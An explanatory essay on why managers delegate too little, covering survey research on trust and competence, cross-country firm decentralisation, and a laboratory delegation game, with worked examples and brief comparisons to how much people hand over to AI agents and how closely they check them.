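# Why managers delegate too little, and whether people do the same with AI agents

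## What counts as delegating too little?

In management, delegation means giving someone else a task and the authority to decide how to do it. Organisations of any size depend on it because the people running them can't do all the work or make all the decisions themselves. Yet managers have a reputation for delegating too little. They keep work they would benefit from handing over, closely monitor the work they do hand over, or take it back. Henry Mintzberg recounts in O’Reilly's *The Inescapable Conundrums of Managing* that in 1978 McCall and colleagues included "Why don't our managers delegate more?" in a list of questions that keep coming up in organisations.

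To explain why managers delegate too little, management researchers have focused on the relationship between manager and subordinate. Psychologists have focused on how people value control and their own work, and economists have focused on who knows what and who bears the loss when something goes wrong. The same question now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. These agents do work that would take a skilled person hours, and whoever starts one has to decide how much to hand over and how closely to watch.

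### Delegating, consulting and handing out tasks

*Determinants of delegation and consultation by managers* (Yukl and Fu, 1999), a study of managers and their subordinates, describes delegation as several practices, including assigning important new tasks, passing on decisions the manager used to make, and giving subordinates more latitude in how they work, up to the authority to act without prior approval. That authority matters most here because it separates delegation from consultation, in which the manager asks subordinates for ideas and concerns but still makes the decision.

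Ruth, a hypothetical regional sales manager, spends an hour every Monday on a report to head office. She pulls the figures, picks out the accounts that look shaky and writes a page of comment. Daniel, an analyst, could do it. If Ruth asks him which accounts worry him and then writes the report herself, she is consulting him. If he fills in the spreadsheet and brings it to her before anything goes out, she has assigned him a task but still makes every choice that matters. She delegates when she lets Daniel pick the accounts, write the comment and send the report without asking her first, even if she reads it afterwards.

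Lundmark, in *A power-sharing perspective on employees’ participatory influence over organizational interventions* (2023), puts these arrangements on a continuum from the manager deciding alone, through consultation and shared decisions on equal terms, to delegation. Managers often mix them within one project. Senior management might decide alone that workloads must change, consult staff on how and when, and delegate the implementation. So whether a manager delegates usually depends on which decision is meant. *Why Aren't You Delegating?*, a piece of advice for managers, gives a rough test for telling assignment from delegation. When people on the team say "I'm happy to help you with this", the manager has probably handed out tasks and kept the responsibility.

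The same distinction applies to work with AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that older automated systems followed predefined workflows, whereas an agent has to interpret vague instructions, so its user gives up much of the control over how the job gets done. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation requires assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into sub-tasks, and therefore involves accountability for the outcome. Accountability is difficult to assign to software, because the user generally has to answer for a bad report written by an agent, whereas Daniel can answer for his own.

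People also seem to distinguish assigning work from delegating authority. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. Someone who lets an agent do nearly everything while approving each step is assigning a lot of work but delegating rather little authority.

### Three ways of holding on

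Ruth may keep writing the report herself. She may give it to Daniel but sit beside him for most of an hour every Monday, questioning each figure. Or she may leave him to it for a few weeks, then dislike a paragraph and rewrite it or take back the whole job.

Keeping the report counts as *under-delegation* only if Ruth could expect a better result, by some stated benchmark, from handing it over. *Micromanagement* means supervising delegated work so closely that the supervision does more harm than the errors it prevents would. *Taking back* means resuming a task, or overruling a decision, after delegating it. This can be sensible, for example if Daniel is sending head office seriously flawed work.

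Micromanagement is hard to identify without comparing the drawbacks of close supervision with those of delegating, though everyday talk tends to skip this comparison. *Helicopter Bosses* (Deen, Kiewitz and colleagues, 2024) presents a 17-item scale for micromanagement, developed using ten samples and 2,098 people. It defines micromanagement as controlling behavior, close monitoring and a focus on detail that are excessive, sustained and unnecessary. An observer could time how long Ruth sits next to Daniel, but whether that is excessive depends on what would have happened had she stayed at her own desk.

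Oktal and Yücel (2023), in *Developing a Measurement Framework and Survey for Micromanagement*, turn this into a small model. A manager chooses the depth of her control, α (how many levels down she intervenes), and its scope, γ (how much of the detail she touches). Intervening brings a benefit at rate b, while the costs of depth and scope, governed by c and d, grow faster than the benefit does:

U = bαγ − cα²γ/2 − dαγ²/2

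The net benefit U is highest at α = 2b/3c and γ = 2b/3d. A manager who exercises less control than this undermanages, and one who exercises more micromanages. Since nobody knows the true b, c and d, managers act on their own estimates. If a manager overestimates the benefit of her interventions by half, she exercises half as much control again on both dimensions, which reduces the net benefit of her supervision to exactly zero. The figure is exactly zero only because of the cost curves Oktal and Yücel chose, and they concede that organisations keep no record of these quantities. Still, the model shows how a manager could exercise too much control in good faith, by overestimating how much her help is worth.

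### Too little by what measure?

"Research shows 9 out of 10 managers do not delegate enough," according to the World Economic Forum's *How to delegate successfully* (2015). What counts as enough depends on the benchmark. Three are in use, and the same manager can delegate enough by one but too little by another.

One standard for judging whether a manager delegates too little is her own payoff, meaning the time or money she gains or loses by handing the task over. It is the easiest standard to measure.

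Another standard is the quality of the work. Vroom and Yetton's normative decision model, which Yukl and Fu draw on, prescribes when a manager should decide alone, consult or delegate to get good decisions that subordinates will accept. Under the model, delegation is not feasible unless the subordinate shares the manager's objectives for the task. If Daniel earned commission on the accounts he was supposed to flag, Ruth should keep the report, however much time delegating it would save her. Richardson, Kluemper and Taylor (2021), in *Too little and too much authority sharing*, judge by how employees perform, both in their set duties and beyond them. Across two studies, they found that consultation and delegation affected performance through employees' sense of empowerment. The effects ranged from negative to positive to curvilinear, depending largely on whether the decisions concerned the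 employee's own job or went beyond it. They identify points at which managers share too little authority and points at which they share too much, so "delegate more" is poor advice without knowing how much authority a manager already shares.

The output of the whole organisation is the widest benchmark, because it includes Daniel's time and whatever he and Ruth would otherwise be doing, but it is also the hardest to measure. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, describes teams as either delegating too little, which wastes what the AI could do, or delegating too much, which lets unreviewed output through. Neither mistake is visible until its consequences appear.

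### A break-even sum

The first benchmark is the manager's own time. Doing the report herself takes Ruth 60 minutes a week. If she delegates it to Daniel, she spends 180 minutes briefing him once, then 10 minutes a week reviewing what he sends. One report in five also needs 45 minutes of repair, which averages 9 minutes a week. Delegating therefore cuts her weekly time on the report from 60 minutes to 19. At 41 minutes saved per week, she will have recovered the time she spent on the briefing in the fifth week.

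If she hovers for 50 minutes instead of reviewing for 10, and reports go wrong as often as before, delegating takes 59 minutes of her time each week. She saves one minute a week and needs 180 weeks, about three and a half years, to recover the time she spent on the briefing.

| What Ruth does | Her weekly cost | Briefing recovered | Net gain over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the report | 60 min | no briefing | 0 |
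| Delegates, reviews for 10 min | 19 min | in week 5 | about 32.5 hours |
| Delegates, hovers for 50 min, same failures | 59 min | after 180 weeks | a loss of about 2 hours |
| Delegates, hovers for 50 min, no failures | 50 min | after 18 weeks | about 5.7 hours |

Even under the bottom row's assumptions, which favor hovering, Ruth spends 40 extra minutes a week to prevent at most 9 minutes of repairs, so on these figures she is micromanaging. But if each failure did as much harm as losing more than 200 minutes, for example because head office cut the team's budget over it, spending 40 minutes to reliably eliminate a one-in-five chance of failure would be worthwhile. Ruth can also be right to keep doing the report herself. If head office plans to scrap it after four more weeks, delegating it would save her 164 minutes but require a 180-minute briefing.

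If one report in five fails, Ruth has a 59% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first four weeks, before she has recovered the time she spent on the briefing. If she takes the report back after three weeks, she will have lost an average of 57 minutes compared with never delegating it, and she may well conclude that delegation does not work.

*Management as AI superpower*, a 2026 essay by the business professor Ethan Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing, applies the same logic to AI. The decision to delegate depends on how long the task would take a person, how likely the AI's output is to be good enough, and how long it takes to request, wait for and check that output. Mollick's example is a seven-hour professional task on which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tied or beat human experts 72% of the time. Someone who tries the AI first, spends an hour checking, and redoes the job after a failure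 saves three hours on average. The remaining four hours include about two for redoing the 28% of tasks that fail, one for checking, and roughly one for writing the request and waiting.

Much of the briefing a person needs happens only once, but an AI agent may need it repeatedly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One engineer said the "cold start problem" was probably the biggest blocker, because the agent lacked the engineer's knowledge of the team's code and explaining it could take longer than doing the work (Anthropic, 2025). Another said they would probably not use Claude for a task that takes under ten minutes. Anthropic has since replaced the models they were discussing, but a ten-minute task still leaves little time for briefing.

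Ruth's calculation leaves out Daniel's time, which could change the answer. If the report takes him 90 minutes and delegating it saves her 41, then once the briefing is over the office gains only if an hour of her time is worth more than about 2.2 hours of his. Below that ratio, delegating helps Ruth but leaves the organisation worse off. The value of her hour depends on what she does with it, and visiting a wavering client is probably worth more than answering more email.

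The example also leaves out learning, which mostly favours delegating. If practice halves Daniel's failure rate, the time Ruth spends on the task each week drops to 14.5 minutes. Daniel also becomes able to take on other work, which managers name as a leading reason to delegate.

Daniel's reaction matters too. Some subordinates think a manager who delegates is shirking her duties, and men jumped to that conclusion more readily than women, according to a researcher quoted by the University at Buffalo (2021). Close involvement can also have benefits that don't show up in a count of errors. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) presents a model in which a manager who steps in may demotivate a subordinate by wasting his effort, but may also motivate him, because stepping in gives her a reason to put in effort that makes his more productive.

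### "Delegation paradox"

The phrase "delegation paradox" appears mainly in practitioner writing and has no settled definition. In *The Delegation Paradox*, Glover (2026) uses it for the idea that managers get better results by giving up control. Glover, an executive at a technology firm, spent a decade checking every report and revising every proposal. He thought this was leadership but later decided he had been a bottleneck. Project Janna's *The Delegation Paradox* is about avoiding both micromanagement and absentee leadership.

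In writing on AI, "delegation paradox" can refer to a loss of skill. *The AI Delegation Paradox*, an April 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, argues that people who stop doing a kind of work lose the ability to check it. Its evidence includes an Anthropic study of 52 engineers learning asynchronous programming. Those with AI help took about as long as the others but scored 50% on a later comprehension test, against 67%. This is evidence about failing to learn a skill, which is not quite the same as losing one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same argument, using the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. If the worry is sound, it is mostly a reason to delegate less, or at least to keep in practice.

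Here "delegation paradox" means the gap between how much managers believe in delegation, or gain from it, and how little they delegate. *Why leaders struggle to delegate effectively*, from People Dynamics, describes a typical version, in which leaders want to trust their teams but also fear losing control.

*Delegate responsibilities and go beyond the task* (García Pont and Canales, 2016) describes a poll of 180 executives at a multinational. García Pont asked whether, as chief executive, they would let the managers below them make a decision affecting a large part of the company. Half said yes, but 70% of that half would change the decision afterwards if they disliked it. That leaves about 27 people, or 15% of the executives, who would delegate the decision and let it stand. Yet 86% of those asked would not want to work for a boss who reversed decisions in this way, and neither would 70%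 of the executives who would not delegate at all.

García Pont reports a similar pattern from other groups of executives. The question was hypothetical, and this group had spent three years trying to loosen a culture they thought too centralised, so the subject was already on their minds. Still, the answers show executives withholding from others what they want for themselves. It is harder to say whether they withhold too much, because a chief executive who lets a bad decision stand may ruin the company, and the poll did not account for that risk.

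## When do managers hand work over, and to whom?

García Pont asked executives what they would do with an imaginary decision. Researchers have also studied what managers do with real decisions. Yukl and Fu noted in 1999 that practitioners had been writing about delegation for forty years, but only a few researchers had studied what leads managers to delegate. They thought the most comprehensive work was by C. R. Leana, who published two papers, in 1986 and 1987, on insurance claims supervisors in a single organisation.

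### Competence, workload and importance

Leana asked supervisors how much they delegated and also measured objectively how much discretion each subordinate had to settle claims. Self-reports alone could mislead, because a supervisor who thinks well of someone may remember giving him more freedom than he had. As Yukl and Fu summarise the results, competent subordinates had more authority on both measures. Supervisors with heavy workloads delegated more, and supervisors delegated less when the decision was important.

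This roughly matches Ruth's break-even sum. She spends less time on repairs if Daniel is competent, each hour he saves her is worth more if she is overloaded, and a failure does more harm if head office sets budgets by the report. So the pattern alone isn't evidence that managers delegate too little, but it doesn't rule that out either, because a supervisor could respond sensibly to all three considerations and still delegate far too little.

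Yukl and Fu tested whether the same factors mattered outside one insurer. They surveyed 87 managers and 396 of their subordinates in two samples. The first had 28 managers and 117 subordinates in 12 organisations, and the second had 59 managers and 279 subordinates at two manufacturers and a health-care organisation. Each manager placed the participating subordinates' initials on an eight-point scale from weak to strong job knowledge, and on a second scale for how far each person shared the manager's objectives for the work. The subordinates reported how much the manager delegated to them and answered three questions on leader–member exchange, a measure of how good the working relationship is between a manager and one particular subordinate.

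The table gives each factor's correlation with delegation and its weight in a regression, which estimates how closely the factor goes with delegation when the others are held constant. Yukl and Fu ran the regression twice, adding relationship quality the second time.

| Factor | Who supplied it | Correlation with delegation | Weight without relationship quality | Weight with relationship quality |
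|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate's competence | manager | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Shared objectives | manager | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Time working together | subordinate | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Subordinate is also a manager | subordinate | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality | subordinate | 0.46 | – | 0.39 |

None of these links is strong. A correlation of 0.29 means competence alone accounts for about 8% of the variation in delegation. The first four factors together account for 18%, and adding relationship quality raises that to 31%.

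Relationship quality looks like by far the strongest predictor of delegation, but the same subordinates rated both, and someone who likes his manager may give higher ratings on every question. Other results hint at this. Subordinates who reported a good relationship also reported more consultation (0.66), more clarifying of tasks (0.45) and more monitoring (0.32), and no other predictor had a significant link with clarifying or monitoring. Perhaps managers simply spend more time with people they get on with. But a general tendency to rate a liked manager highly would produce much the same figures, and Yukl and Fu entered relationship quality last because they expected it to inflate the results. In two earlier samples that Schriesheim and colleagues analysed in 1992, the correlation between relationship quality and delegation was only about 0.2.

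Once relationship quality is in the regression, shared objectives no longer predict delegation. People who share their manager's objectives may get on better with her, and she may delegate more to them for that reason. Or an effect of shared objectives may be wrongly attributed to relationship quality because the relationship score is inflated. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. The competence result is smaller but more reliable, because managers rated competence while subordinates reported delegation, and the weight on competence hardly changes between the two regressions.

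On average, more competent subordinates had more authority, but they reported being monitored about as much as everyone else (the correlation between competence and monitoring was 0.00).

Competence didn't predict consultation either, once Yukl and Fu controlled for the other factors. They suggest that consulting a novice carries little risk, since the manager can ignore a weak suggestion. Ruth can ask anyone on the team which accounts look shaky, but she has to be more careful about who sends the report.

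### Developing people, up to a point

Yukl and Fu also asked managers to explain their decisions about delegation. MBA students interviewed each of the 28 managers in the first sample for about half an hour. Yukl and Fu used the answers to write questions for a follow-up survey of 106 managers, 54 from the second sample and 52 who were attending training workshops. All 28 interviewees and 90% of the managers in the follow-up said they had responsibilities they delegated to nobody. Common examples were budgeting, financial control and staff appraisal.

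In the follow-up survey, 97% of managers said developing subordinates' skills and confidence was a moderately or very important reason to delegate, while 68% said the same about reducing their own workload. But 76% also said it was moderately or very important to keep very important tasks and decisions for themselves, and 58% said this about tasks where mistakes would be highly visible. 51% thought it important to keep tasks they could do better than their subordinates.

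When choosing whom to delegate to, 95% of managers said it was important that the person be dependable and self-reliant, 88% that they have more expertise than others, and 76% that they need to develop skills. The average ratings on a four-point scale were 3.6, 3.4 and 3.1. These gaps are modest but too large to put down to chance. Although managers said their main reason for delegating was to develop people, they gave less weight to a person's need to develop skills than to dependability or expertise.

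These answers can all be true, since a manager can develop people on small jobs and save the large ones for whoever already has the skill. But managers keep many important decisions and give the rest to more experienced colleagues, which makes it hard for less experienced people to learn to make them. Some managers may also have given answers that made them look good. Only 23% said that getting rid of tedious tasks was an important reason to delegate, and only 24% said that they held on to tasks they enjoyed.

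### What trust consists of

Managers often explain these choices by saying that they do or don't trust someone, which can mean several things. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does, in the expectation that he will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control him. They trace it to three judgements about that person:

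- *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. A good technical analyst may be the wrong person to ring an important customer.
- *Benevolence*, or goodwill, is wanting to do right by the person who trusts him, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- *Integrity* is sticking to principles that the other person finds acceptable, which includes keeping promises.

People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, and this matters most before they know much about the person in question.

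Sorted this way, the survey findings differ more than they first appear to. The competence ratings measure ability. The scale for shared objectives mixes goodwill with integrity, because it covers both whether the subordinate supported the manager's objectives and whether they would work hard for them unsupervised. Dependability, the quality managers valued most when choosing someone, mainly reflects integrity. Relationship quality doesn't measure the manager's trust, because the subordinate supplied the score, and a subordinate may rate the relationship highly while the manager doubts their ability.

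In Mayer and colleagues' model, the importance of a task is part of the risk. They propose that a manager compares her trust in someone with the risk she sees in the situation, and goes ahead if the trust is greater. Ruth might therefore trust Daniel as much on Monday as on Friday and still give him only the Friday job. They also treat monitoring as a sign that someone is avoiding the risk. By that standard, Ruth takes very little risk on Daniel if she sits beside him while he writes.

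Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, tested much of this model by combining 132 independent samples. They found that judgements of ability, goodwill and integrity helped to predict risk taking and job performance even after accounting for trust itself. Many theorists had assumed that these qualities affect behaviour only by creating trust. If the same holds for managers, some will give work to a skilled subordinate they don't much trust. This is a guess, because the analysis covered trust in leaders and coworkers, not in subordinates.

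### No record, no work

In the model, a manager who takes the risk of giving an employee a critical task thinks better of him if he does it well and worse if he botches it. A manager who never takes that risk has no outcome to learn from.

Suppose Ruth will hand over the report only to someone she thinks has at least an 80% chance of getting it right. She thinks Daniel is equally likely to be a strong analyst, who would get 90% of reports right, or a weak one, who would get 60% right. She therefore puts his chance at 75% and keeps the report. A year later her estimate is still 75%, because she hasn't seen him write one. Two good reports in a row would have raised it to just over 80%, and a strong analyst would get two in a row right 81% of the time. Ruth's estimate is reasonable, and her standard may be sensible for any single Monday. But if she applies it every Monday, she will never give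 Daniel the report, even if he is a strong analyst.

Ruth is right to keep the report herself if all that matters is the quality of next week's. But over a few years of reports, the chance that Daniel is good is probably worth risking a couple of bad ones, unless a single failure would be disastrous. This is one way a manager can delegate too little without making a bad decision on any particular day.

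Starting with smaller jobs only partly solves this problem. Because ability is specific to a domain, Ruth may learn little from Daniel's good record on spreadsheets about whether he can judge which clients are wavering. Close supervision can also make a good record less informative. Mayer and colleagues point out that under strong controls, people may attribute an employee's good behaviour to the controls. If Ruth checks every figure before it goes out, she can't tell from a run of clean reports whether Daniel could have produced them alone.

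The trap doesn't seem inescapable, since managers in Yukl and Fu's survey delegated somewhat more to people who had worked for them longer. Yukl and Fu warn, however, that capable subordinates tend to be promoted and poor ones tend to leave, which makes it hard to compare newcomers with veterans. The survey also collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show who got a first chance and what came of it.

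Friendships at work may affect whom managers delegate to. In a field study and two laboratory studies, *Not very competent but connected* (2022) found that when the evidence about an employee's competence was mixed, managers were more willing to delegate if the employee was central to the friendship network at work or belonged to the same friendship cliques as the manager. The managers read these ties as signs of a good reputation. The ties made no difference for employees who were plainly excellent or plainly poor.

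It makes some sense to use reputation when there is little else to go on, and well-liked colleagues may be better at work that depends on cooperation. But the effect falls on the people a manager would learn most about from a trial. If two analysts are both middling, Ruth is more likely to give the report to the one she has lunch with, and after a few good reports he will have a track record too. The other analyst may be just as able, but Ruth will then have even less reason to give them a trial.

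### Does trust come first?

A survey taken at one time can't establish causes, so Yukl and Fu don't claim that managers delegate because they trust. They suspect that some of the causes run both ways. Competent people may get more authority, and people also become competent by using it. A manager may even rate someone as competent partly because she has already given him important work and would like to think she chose well.

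The regression also pooled all the pairs of managers and subordinates. Some managers may delegate to nearly everyone and be popular for it, while others delegate less and are less popular. That would produce a correlation between delegation and good relationships even if no manager delegated more to the subordinates she got on with best.

*Delegation outcomes* reports an experiment with 304 people, who rated a leader's ability and performance more highly when the leader delegated. A longitudinal survey of 109 people repeated and extended the result, and linked delegation to job satisfaction through how likeable employees found the leader. This matters for Yukl and Fu's largest correlation, because they measured the relationship by asking subordinates for their opinion of it. Subordinates may report a good relationship because the manager delegates to them.

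Delegation doesn't reliably create goodwill, however. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research: How to Delegate Decision-Making Strategically* describes work on how handing someone responsibility for a choice can damage the relationship, and offers ways to delegate decisions more fairly. Daniel might welcome the authority to choose which accounts to flag, but he might also notice that he will now have to explain his choices to the account holders.

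### Firms in trusting places

One way round the problem is to look at trust that existed before a particular manager and subordinate met. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) did this in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, using almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in 12 countries. In the summer of 2006, their interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really made decisions about hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing.

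Interviewers scored the last three from 1 (headquarters decided everything) to 5 (the plant manager did). They asked follow-up questions to get past formal job descriptions. A plant manager who needed sign-off but had never been refused it scored 4, and one whose headquarters agreed about 80% of the time scored 3. The managers didn't know that anyone was scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing.

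Bloom and colleagues measured trust as the share of people in the region around a firm's headquarters who told the World Values Survey that most people can be trusted. Where trust was one standard deviation (12 percentage points) higher, firms were about 0.15 standard deviations more decentralised. With a full set of controls, including country, industry, firm size and employees' education, the figure fell to 0.07. On that estimate, moving from the least trusting region in the data, Assam in India, to the most trusting, Norrland in Sweden, would raise decentralisation by 0.37 standard deviations.

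Trust seemed to matter more where the chief executive worked at a different site from the plant. The coefficient on trust was 0.96 for those firms and a statistically insignificant 0.29 for firms where the two shared a site. Bloom and colleagues expected this difference because a chief executive at the same site can check on the plant herself. But the difference could easily be chance, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two groups are treated as independent.

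They explain the link between trust and decentralisation with a model in which the chief executive's time is scarce. Plant managers deal with a share F of the problems that come up and pass the rest to her. She trusts them to handle a share λ of theirs correctly. She gets everything right herself, but dealing with all of one plant's problems would take a fraction h of her time. This gives:

output per plant = 1 − F(1 − λ)

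number of plants she can run = 1 / ((1 − F)h)

Suppose h is a quarter. She can run 8 plants if plant managers handle half the problems, and 20 if they handle 80%. Suppose also that each plant produces one unit when all goes well and its manager is paid half a unit, and ignore the cost of training, which the full model includes. If she trusts plant managers to get 90% of their problems right, the more decentralised firm earns 8.4 units after pay and the more centralised one earns 3.6. If she trusts them to get only 40% right, the more decentralised firm earns 0.4 units and the more centralised one earns 1.6, so she does better to keep more decisions.

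On these invented numbers, a chief executive in a low-trust region who delegates little may be doing the right thing, depending on whether her distrust is accurate. If she believes plant managers would get 40% right when they would actually get 90% right, she is giving up most of what the firm could earn, even though her choice is prudent given what she believes.

Bloom and colleagues ran a stricter test using multinationals, because plants in the same country can have owners from countries that trust its people to different degrees. French people, for example, tend to trust Belgians more than they trust the British. Across 422 foreign-owned plants with data on this kind of trust, plant managers had more autonomy where people in the owner's country had more trust in people in the plant's country. This held after the researchers allowed for the general characteristics of both countries, so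 the result can't be explained just by Swedish firms decentralising everywhere or plants in Britain being harder to run.

They then used religious similarity between the two countries to predict trust, because it goes back centuries and no firm's policy could have created it. The estimated effect of trust grew from about 1.7 to 3.1. This shows that trust causes decentralisation only if religious similarity affects decentralisation through trust alone. That is debatable, since a shared religion might also make it easier to communicate or to agree on how a business should run. But the result held after controlling for distance, colonial ties, legal origin and a common language. It is better evidence than Yukl and Fu's that trust leads to delegation, though it concerns trust between whole populations and does little to explain why Ruth trusts one analyst more than another.

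Even among these firms, country and industry explained only 19% of the differences in plant managers' autonomy. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error. When interviewers questioned a second manager at a different plant in 72 of the firms, the two scores correlated at only 0.51. But firms in the same country and industry still differed a good deal in how much their headquarters delegated to plant managers.

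## Do people keep control even when it costs them?

Bloom and colleagues' survey shows how much headquarters delegate, but not whether a chief executive would do better to delegate a decision she keeps, because nobody sees what her firm would have earned if she had. In a laboratory game, the experimenters set the payoffs, so they can calculate what keeping control costs. They can also ask the players what they expected. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) built such a game in *The Lure of Authority*, using a 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

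### Control against effort

In the model, two people must choose one of many projects. The *principal* starts with the *decision right*, the recognised authority to make the final choice, and may hand it to the *agent*. One project is best for the principal and another is best for the agent, but all the projects look alike until someone investigates. Each person decides privately how hard to search. A harder search costs more but is more likely to reveal what every project is worth.

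The person without the decision right can only recommend a project. The decision-maker ignores the recommendation and takes their own favourite unless their search has found nothing, in which case they do well to accept it, because picking a project at random is worse on average than choosing none. The person without the decision right therefore has less reason to search, since what they find matters only when the decision-maker's search fails.

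Delegating makes the principal less likely to get her favourite project, but it also makes the agent search harder, so she can search less herself. Whether she benefits overall depends on how much she likes the agent's favourite. Ruth gives up little by letting Daniel choose if they mostly agree on what belongs in the report, but she gives up more if he would rather leave out accounts that his friends look after.

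Fehr and colleagues gave each party 40 points for their own favourite and 10 points if they chose no project. In a treatment called HIGH, where the two parties' interests were closely aligned, each also got 35 points from the other's favourite. Compared with no project, then, the principal gains 30 points from her favourite and 25 from the agent's. Let E be the probability that her search succeeds, which costs her 25E² points, and let e be the probability that his does. Her expected payoff is:

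keeping the decision right: 10 + 30E + 25(1 − E)e − 25E²

delegating: 10 + 25e + 30(1 − e)E − 25E²

If she keeps the decision right, she gets her favourite whenever her search succeeds, and his favourite only when her search fails and his succeeds. If she delegates, his favourite takes priority, so she gets hers only when his search fails and hers succeeds.

To predict how hard each will search, the model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices at which neither party could gain by searching more or less, given what the other does. In HIGH, whoever holds the decision right should search hard enough for a 45% chance of success, and the other party hard enough for a 35% chance. That gives:

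keeping the decision right: 10 + 13.50 + 4.81 − 5.06 ≈ 23.3

delegating: 10 + 11.25 + 5.78 − 3.06 ≈ 24.0

The chance that the principal or the agent finds something is 64% whether or not she delegates. If she delegates, she gets the agent's favourite instead of her own in about 26% of cases. She loses 5 points each time this happens, or 1.3 points on average, but saves 2.0 points by searching less, so she comes out 0.7 points ahead. In another treatment, LOW, the agent's favourite gives her only 20 points. She then loses 20 points each time she gets it instead of her own, and expects 17.3 points from delegating, compared with 20.1 from keeping control.

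### Thirty-six cards

The experiment had 504 participants, including those in the control treatments, mostly students at two universities in Zurich. Each principal saw 36 cards on a screen. One was face up and worth 10 points to each party. Of the 35 face-down cards, one red card was the principal's favourite, one blue card was the agent's, and 33 white cards were worth nothing. In each of ten rounds, the principal met a new, randomly chosen agent and decided whether to keep the decision right or hand it over irrevocably. Both then chose a search effort from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of learning what all the cards were.

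Four treatments differed only in what each party earned from the other's favourite. The payoffs in the table are the principal's.

| Treatment | Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Predicted payoff, keeping / delegating | Actual payoff, keeping / delegating | How often principals delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 20 | 20 | 20.1 / 17.3 | 19.0 / 15.0 | 13.9% |
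| PLOW | 20 | 35 | 20.1 / 17.2 | 18.3 / 17.6 | 16.3% |
| HIGH | 35 | 35 | 23.3 / 24.0 | 19.1 / 24.9 | 35.5% |
| PHIGH | 35 | 20 | 23.3 / 25.6 | 18.4 / 26.6 | 42.7% |

Principals delegated more often when it paid, so they took the money into account. But in the two treatments where a principal who cared only about her expected earnings would always delegate, principals delegated only about 40% of the time. Even in the PHIGH treatment, where delegating paid best, 40% of principals never delegated.

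The principals who delegated earned 30% more than those who kept control in HIGH and 45% more in PHIGH, far above the 3% and 10% that the model predicts. The difference came from the agents' effort. In PHIGH, agents searched less than predicted when the principal kept control (an average effort of 17 rather than 35) and more than predicted when she delegated (65 rather than 55). Agents in PHIGH also gained from delegation, and the two parties together earned about 45 points when the principal delegated and 34 when she didn't.

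Low expectations of agents' effort don't explain most decisions to keep control. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how much effort they expected from agents. Those who delegated expected 56 in HIGH and 62 in PHIGH, close to the 59 and 65 that agents actually chose. For each decision to keep control, the researchers then used the principal's stated beliefs to calculate whether she would have earned more by delegating. She would have in 68% of cases in HIGH and 92% in PHIGH.

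That calculation slightly favours delegation, because it compares principals' actual effort when in control, which was often too high, with the ideal effort after delegating. The researchers therefore repeated it assuming that a principal would not search at all after delegating, which was the most common choice. The figures fell to 47% in HIGH and 75% in PHIGH. Judged by the principals' own beliefs, roughly a third to a half of the decisions to keep control were sensible in HIGH, but most were not in PHIGH.

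Principals may also not have noticed a predicted gain of only 0.7 points in ten rounds. Fehr and colleagues therefore ran a 50-round version with a larger predicted gain, in which delegating was predicted to earn 31 points and keeping control 26.5. Delegation rose over roughly the first half and then levelled off. In the last 25 rounds, principals delegated 56.5% of the time. Some principals were evidently still learning during the ten-round game, but others kept control even with two and a half hours of practice.

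### Working too hard, or not at all

People with the decision right searched harder than was worthwhile, even given what they expected of the other party. Principals in the LOW treatment, for example, averaged an effort of 66, when about 55 would have earned them the most.

Depending on the treatment, agents without authority chose zero effort roughly 30% to 50% of the time, and principals who had delegated behaved similarly. This is odd because a small effort costs almost nothing. In the HIGH treatment, an agent typically expected the principal to choose a search effort of 59, which left a 41% chance that the principal would fail and need the agent's advice. With an effort of 5, the agent had a 5% chance of success, and his advice would then be worth 30 points to him. His expected gain was about 0.6 points, and the effort cost 0.06.

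Resentment doesn't explain this well, although earlier experiments had found that people return fewer favours when someone exerts control over them. When a computerised coin toss decided who held the decision right, agents had no one to blame, yet they searched about as hard as before in each role. Confusion doesn't explain it well either, because agents who made no effort as subordinates searched at least as hard as the others when they were in charge.

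### Overruled

Suppose Ruth has delegated the report to Daniel and then hears from a client who is about to leave. She tells Daniel, but he works from his own list and leaves the client out. The report is as useful to her as it would have been if the client had never called, but she may be less willing to delegate next time.

Fehr and colleagues found something like this among principals who had just delegated and ended up with the agent's favourite card. Some had learned nothing from their own search. Others had found their own favourite and recommended it, but the agent had also found his and chose it instead. The card was worth the same to both groups, but the overruled principals were about 13 to 22 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round. The researchers held effort constant in every estimate, and the size of the gap depended on what else they held constant.

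Principals who found their favourite and got it, because the agent had found nothing, were if anything more likely to delegate again. This is evidence against the idea that a successful search makes a principal more confident and so more eager to be in charge. A questionnaire after the 50-round game also suggests that principals disliked being overruled. They rated an outcome 4.59 out of 7 when the agent had overruled them and 5.97 when they had known nothing, although both outcomes paid them the same.

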